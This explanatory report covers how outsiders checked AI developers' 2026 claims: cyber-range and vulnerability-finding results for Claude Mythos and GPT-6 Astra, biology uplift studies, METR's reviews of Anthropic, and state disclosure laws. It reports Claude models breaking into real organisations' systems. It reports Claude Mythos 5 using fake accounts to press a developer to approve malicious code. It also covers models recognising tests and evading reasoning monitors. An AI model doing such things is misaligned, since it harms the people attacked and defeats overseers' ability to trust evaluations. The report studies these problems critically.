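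OpenAI applies a precautionary standard to cyber risk. A model reaches its "Critical" level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems. A model also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level for its model Astra, which was then unreleased. This uncertainty was a good reason for precautions but weak evidence that Astra had reached the level. Developers also have mixed motives, because a reputation for dangerous power can attract customers, while a finding of low risk makes a model easier to sell.

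### Anthropic's claims for Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing to give access to organisations such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation so that they could find and fix flaws in important software (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic said Claude Mythos could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to a program's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a now-repaired 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, according to a passage quoted in *Claude Mythos & Cybersecurity* (brontosaurusrex, 2026). Anthropic also said Mythos was better than most security experts at finding flaws.

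Only the comparison with experts is a claim of superhuman performance, and a list of the model's discoveries is poor evidence for it. Mythos found a flaw that everyone else had missed for 27 years, but the list leaves out flaws that people found and Mythos missed. A fair test would give Mythos and a group of experts the same unfamiliar software and the same budget, then count the confirmed flaws each found.

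Outsiders could check very little at first. That April, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck searched the CVE list, a public catalogue of software flaws. VulnCheck reported that 40 entries credited Anthropic's researchers and that only one explicitly mentioned Glasswing. Anthropic had said it was working on disclosing thousands of serious flaws. The public list would be short if the company was waiting for repairs, but also if it had exaggerated.

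The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender made a broader objection in September. In *「超知能」近づく？* (2026), the Japanese version of an *MIT Technology Review* essay, they argue that AI companies advertise such results to make their products seem powerful, and that experts who look into them repeatedly find less than the companies announced. One of their examples is OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed similar incidents involving their own models. Gebru and Bender attribute the incidents mainly to poor security, and say that talk of runaway models shifts responsibility from the companies to their products.

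Their point about responsibility is a good one however capable the models are. But poor security is not much evidence that a model lacks ability, because human hackers also exploit it. Success against poor security doesn't show whether a model could get into a well-defended network.

### Flaws reported and flaws fixed

Anthropic later found a way to publish some evidence without revealing the flaws. It keeps a public ledger with a hash of each finding, a string of characters computed from the finding's details. Nobody can work out the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recompute the hash to check whether the company has changed them since recording it. The hash doesn't show that the flaw is real, and the dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records.

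The table gives the figures for 2 November 2026. The last figure comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), and the rest come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
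| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Repaired, by Anthropic's count | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger, by VulnCheck's count | 217 |

VulnCheck started from the ledger's 7,349 entries and removed 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, which left 5,276 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Of these, 217 were marked as fixed, 4,866 more had been reported to maintainers, and 193 had not yet been reported. The 217 fixes are about 4% of the flaws reported to maintainers. Garrity instead compares them with all 37,966 findings and calls the result a "staggering failure", but maintainers can't be expected to fix flaws that nobody has told them about.

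The two counts of repairs differ because Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they replied to the report (Cornelißen, 2026, in *Glasswing*), while VulnCheck's 217 covers only those with the status "fixed" in the ledger. Anthropic's figure is the better measure of how many flaws people have repaired, about 12% of those reported. In May the dashboard had listed 97 repairs for 1,596 reports, or 6%, according to a passage quoted on the security mailing list Openwall (2026). By this measure repairs were speeding up, although the ledger gained only 15 "fixed" entries between early September and November.

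Neither count includes flaws that Glasswing's partners found and quietly fixed in their own products. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. That gives it an interest in the subject, but its individual figures match the ledger.

A flaw may be real even if no one has repaired it. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company can't review its own findings fast enough. The number of repairs therefore depends on how much time people have as well as how good the model is.

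The outside firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but they had reviewed only 17% of all findings, prioritizing serious flaws. If the same rate held for the other 31,590, about 35,800 of all findings would be real. If only half of those 31,590 were real, the total number of real findings would be about 21,800. The 94.2% also includes duplicates of known flaws and flaws that maintainers see no reason to fix.

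Reports that no outside firm has checked may be much less reliable. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 reports from Anthropic. Of the 25 he had judged, he rejected 19, about three-quarters, as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity. He had yet to decide on the other nine. This is only one project, but it is a reason not to count all 37,966 findings as flaws.

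VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 flaws with CVE entries that it attributes to Anthropic. This is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, because Anthropic reported them privately to give maintainers time to act first. The public record shows that Claude models can find many real flaws, but it cannot show whether they are better at it than most experts.

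### The UK institute's first tests of Mythos

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests of Mythos Preview in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level exercises, which require exploiting a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025.

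Real attacks combine many such steps, so the institute also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One called The Last Ones has 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

This was good outside evidence of a large advance, but the network was an easy target. It was small and weakly defended, with weaknesses planted for the attacker to find. Nobody was watching for intruders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute said it could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems. The 20 hours was also an estimate, so the test did not compare Mythos with people.

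### The hardest network, December 2026

The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The builders followed many standard defensive practices and did not deliberately leave a way in.

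On 1 December the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised this network without human help in every completed run. The table includes the earlier results. The figures for May, when the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, come from Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

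| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
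| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. The other results are unlikely to be luck. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions were below 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of winning twelve out of twelve.

GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Some reports contrasted this with the five months people spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects that this compares building a test with passing it. Neither figure shows how long a human attacker would need, so the result is evidence of a dangerous ability but not of a superhuman one.

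Three of the conditions limit what the result means for a real company.

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. This does not weaken the evidence of what the models can do, but a member of the public would probably get much less help. OpenAI says that in its tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI gives approved security researchers a version that refuses less often, and anyone who stole a model could try to remove its safeguards.

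A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They still had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after first getting into the network. The runs are therefore much better evidence that the models can take over a network from inside than that they can break in from outside. The institute plans to test the two separately.

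The lack of active defenders is probably the most important limitation. Zero Energy had automatic security controls, but no security team watching the network and responding. A real company's team might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack and disconnect the affected machines. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, suggests that the model was relatively weak at avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Irregular's individual tests of network attack and of finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

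The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways to break in.

The institute thinks the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating, because the models carried out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The extra access makes it debatable whether they carried out the whole attack. But the result is strong evidence against the objection that AI systems succeed only where security is poor. Two models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, and repeatedly took over a network that specialists had designed to resist them.

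### A written test for virologists

In biology, most of the early evidence came from written exams. One of the best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed it to measure practical help with troubleshooting virology experiments. It originally had 322 questions, many with images, and excludes explicitly hazardous material.

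Virologists specialise, so Götting and colleagues gave each expert a separate set of questions from that person's own areas. The experts averaged 22.1%, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, scored 43.8% on the whole test. Götting and colleagues also compared o3 with each expert on just the questions that expert had answered, and o3 did better than 94% of the experts.

This is a stronger human baseline than most benchmarks have, because it compares the model with specialists on their own subjects. The scores are very low partly because of the marking. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. On a question with five statements, someone who judges each one correctly 74% of the time would get the whole question right about 22% of the time (0.74⁵). Judging each statement correctly 85% of the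 time would raise that to about 44%.

Scores from different versions of the test are not comparable. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), from OpenAI, uses 350 virology questions from SecureBio and gives the average human score as 40%. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 279-question version and uses only the 107 questions that need no image. Anyone claiming that a model beats virologists therefore has to specify which questions were used, how the answers were marked, and which people the model was compared with.

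Two biology tests can also give opposite results when the same model is compared with humans. According to OpenAI's model card, o3 scored highest of the models tested on both the virology questions and a set of 108 short-answer questions about faulty laboratory procedures. It beat the human average on the virology questions, but on the other set every model scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience.

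### Novices in a laboratory

The main worry about biology is that a model could enable someone with little training to do dangerous work. Researchers test this with uplift studies. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest randomised trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 novices attempted five tasks that stood in for the stages of producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use language models. The researchers who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

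Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). There was also no significant difference on any single task. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059). They also needed less time and fewer attempts for that task.

So few people finished that the main result is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from about 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, and a gain of 6 points would nearly double the completion rate. An 80% chance of detecting a true doubling would require about 320 people in each group, four times as many as the trial had. In an analysis that combined the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.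 The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it does not rule out a substantial benefit.

A model can do well on the written test and still be of little help in the laboratory. Experts wrote the test questions, so each one describes the problem precisely and includes the facts needed to solve it. A novice in the laboratory may not notice a problem, or may describe it too vaguely for the model to help. Novices are also less able to recognise a bad answer or ask the right follow-up question, and some laboratory skills come only with practice. The Oxford study of patients and chatbots found a similar gap between what models can do alone and what people achieve with them.

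For the same reason, the trial provides little evidence about people who already have training. They can describe a problem properly and carry out good advice, so the same model might help them much more.

A trial like this also goes out of date quickly. The last participants finished in August 2025, the results appeared in February 2026, and by December the models they had used were well over a year old. Repeating a laboratory trial with a new model takes months of people's time, compared with hours for a written test. Participants with more practice in using AI might also have benefited more. One solution would be to repeat the trial regularly with current models, using the same tasks and rules, so that researchers could see whether the benefit was growing.

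### Why a failed test does not show that an ability is absent

A single success shows that a model can do a task under the test's conditions, but a failure shows only that it did not do the task with the prompts, tools, time and computing budget it had. Weak elicitation, meaning a poor choice of these, is the most common reason to distrust a negative result.

In the AI Security Institute's April tests, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network. The institute warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office systems that came first. The model was also still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. A month later, a newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. The newer version may have been better, but anyone relying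 on the April failure would have been out of date within weeks. The institute similarly warned that GPT-5.6 Sol, which did not solve Zero Energy, might have done so with more time, a larger budget or different prompts.

Two evaluators can also disagree about the same model. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The institute later reported that the model had taken over its hardened network in all 11 completed runs. The two evaluations probably used different targets, starting access and budgets, and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Irregular's result fairly described its own tests, but it did not show that GPT-6 Astra would fail against every well-defended network.

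A small number of attempts makes the problem worse. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could be as high as about 26%. Even a 1% rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, since 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success and would cost $16,800 at $168 each. A defender who notices the first few failures could stop such an attacker, but nobody did so in these simulations.

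On long tasks, a model that nearly always fails may also be only a modest improvement away from usually succeeding. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model has to get each one right on the first try. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes the whole attack about 3% of the time (0.9³²). If it succeeds at each step 99% of the time, it completes the attack 72% of the time. This is why the institute's average of 22 steps out of 32 was more informative than the number of complete runs.

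Rapid progress makes negative results go out of date even sooner. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and by May two new models had substantially exceeded that trend. The first estimate implies a 2.8-fold increase in a year, and the second implies a nearly sixfold increase.

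Testers can make a negative result more convincing by raising the computing budget until the score stops improving, letting specialists adjust the prompts and tools, and training the model on similar tasks. They can also run the same set-up on tasks the model is known to be capable of, much as Weber's critics fed known pulses into their detectors. If the model fails those too, something is probably wrong with the test. Testers should report how many attempts they made and which version they tested, because a stronger model or a larger computing budget requires a new test.

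## Outside checks on AI companies' own claims, 2026

Most outsiders can test only released products, but many of a developer's safety claims are about things outsiders cannot see, such as unreleased models or how the company monitors the models its own staff use. The UK's AI Security Institute needed OpenAI's cooperation to test GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, much more access than before. METR repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found the company's own evidence for this inadequate.

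### What each level of access can show

Anyone who can use a released model can refute a claim that it never does something, and can establish a minimum for its abilities. METR used only public models for its November 2026 update on how well AI can do AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Tests of public models are weak evidence about the stronger models a company keeps to itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the period up to 15 July, when only the company's staff could use its most capable model.

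Early access lets evaluators check claims about a model's abilities while the developer can still delay the release or add safeguards. If the developer keeps training the model, someone has to test it again.

Safeguards can make a model refuse tasks it could complete, so evaluators need a version without them to measure what the model can do. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 hacking tasks and completes 5 of the 10 it attempts. The refusals don't show whether it could have done the other 90. Running the same tasks with the safeguards on and off also shows how much protection they give.

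Checking claims about training, monitoring and the use of models inside a company requires access to documents and staff. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared internal material, answered written questions and made key employees available for interviews. For a similar review in March 2026, METR (2026) saw five passages Anthropic had withheld from the public and got answers to more than two dozen questions. This access lets evaluators check a company's argument against its own records, but only the records the company gives them.

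Preparing records for an outside check can expose a company's mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering material for METR, the company found more transcripts, which revealed a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other incident as serious.

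In October, Anthropic began to give METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now have desks, company equipment and internal tools at Anthropic. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what counts as sensitive.

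Evaluators need access, but others must also be able to repeat their tests. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, said that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare. Hugging Face was discussing its own evaluation work with Anthropic. Solaiman added that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models secret.

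How often evaluators check a company also matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a June progress report, METR (2026) said that deeper access had let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats of its earlier work. It considers regular checks of a whole company more promising than checking each model at release. This makes sense because a misaligned model could do harm inside the company months before the public can use it.

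### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. In its August report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of 15 July 2026. It had called this risk very low in its previous report, in February.

Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. It also thinks it very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment throughout its behaviour that nobody has noticed, based partly on experience with earlier models and partly on its tests. It expects monitoring and other safeguards to prevent much of the harm that a misaligned model might attempt.

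On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

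The reason matters because the models' abilities are growing quickly. If there is a 1% chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, the risk is at most 1%, even if the safeguards and alignment training are worthless. If the chance is 50% for the next model, the risk could be anything up to 50%, depending on how well the safeguards and training work. METR's agreement about the July models therefore gives little reassurance about their successors.

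The internal version of Anthropic's report included examples that the public version left out. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders still cannot judge whether METR interpreted them correctly.

This review predates METR's employee-like access. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight" and used only the internal report, so they could assess Anthropic's reasoning but not whether it had described its monitoring or test results accurately. Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing. METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments, and none affected the review's conclusions. Anthropic's own report had already listed stronger hidden abilities and undetected evaluation awareness among the possible flaws in its argument.

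METR had reached a similar verdict in May on the part of Anthropic's February report about the risk of AI automating research. METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence. That evidence included a staff survey, which METR considered too small and poorly worded. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

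On 5 November METR published two documents about AI research at Anthropic, for which it had much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. More access probably improved METR's judgment, but it also meant that readers had to take more of that judgment on trust.

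### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model shows signs of detecting that it is being tested. A model that can tell a test from real work may behave better during the test.

*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. The system card, OpenAI's safety report on the models, found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). The model may therefore have become better at recognising tests rather than better behaved.

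Suppose a model takes an improper action in 10% of real tasks and 10% of tests it doesn't recognise, but never in a test it does recognise. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured rate of improper actions is 2%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.5%. The successor looks four times safer, although its rate in real tasks is still 10%.

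Researchers can look for evaluation awareness by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But the system card also reported that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors that read this reasoning. A lack of remarks about being tested is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that the model took the test for real work.

Evaluators have disagreed with Anthropic more than once about how much a model's awareness of being tested affects the results. In its March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) mainly objected that this awareness might have weakened the alignment results. Later in the year, during a test by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)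 reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether they did so because of better training or because they recognised the test.

A model's behaviour can also look worse than it otherwise would because the model believes it is in a test. In the four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed, Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A critic's list reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later walked back that position. The models may have thought nobody could get hurt, but they still broke into real systems.

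A large difference between a model's behaviour in tests and its behaviour in ordinary work would suggest that the tests are misleading. Developers hold most records of ordinary work, so outside evaluators would need internal access to compare the two.

### What staff may tell evaluators

Documents rarely contain everything an evaluator needs, so employees have to be able to speak openly. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests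 before safety. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, though he considered communicating with METR part of his job.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Even if OpenAI was justified in the firings, employees who are unsure of the rules may now tell evaluators less. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the firings had already discouraged open disagreement on safety. Companies could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing with each evaluator, before a review starts, on what staff may discuss.

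### Dependence on money and access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that independent evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether METR meets this standard is disputed. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR does not come close to being independent.

METR has disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would often have to withdraw from an audit. METR refuses cash from AI companies for its work but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges says is worth millions of dollars. It also received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND. That programme's money came from Coefficient Giving,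 a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR, but admits to having no proof.

METR has to run the models to test them, so its free use of them is less troubling than it sounds. METR has also been willing to call Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which suggests that it does not simply approve whatever the company says. Undisclosed interests are more troubling. For example, Epoch AI could not reveal who had paid for FrontierMath because of its agreement with OpenAI.

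Gyges's best argument is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. The examiners who work inside banks, to whom Anthropic compares METR, have legal powers, and a bank cannot send them away. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. In its May, October and November reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about catastrophic risk, so nobody knows how Anthropic would react if METR concluded that the risk was high.

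Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of verification is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or disprove. Cotra says evaluators should instead investigate the important questions themselves and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant and spot an evaluator who was too friendly to the company. METR's November assessment fell well short of this ideal because Anthropic removed so much of the evidence.

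Governments could reduce evaluators' dependence by paying them and guaranteeing their access. Anthropic has said it aims to publish a proposal for government support by 15 December 2026.

### What state laws require

Three US states have passed laws on what large AI developers must disclose, and one also requires outside audits. The table uses *New York RAISE Act* by The Paypers (November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

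| Law | In force from | Disclosure | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 15 days | No annual audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | No annual audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other two | Annual independent audit from 2028 |

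A safety framework explains how a developer will assess and limit severe risks. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. That is a small sum for Anthropic, whose revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Disclosure gives outsiders a specific claim to check, but not the access they need to check it. Companies can also disclose only what they have noticed. Anthropic found its fourth break-in about seven months after it happened, and no reporting deadline would have helped before then. California's law also protects whistleblowers, which can bring false claims to light but is not a form of verification.

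Illinois will be the first state to require yearly audits, and developers covered by the law will not be able to opt out as they can with a voluntary review. The audits' value will depend on what the auditors can see and whether they test the company's claims or only check its paperwork. Yearly audits may also be too infrequent, given how much models improved in the UK institute's network tests between April and December 2026.
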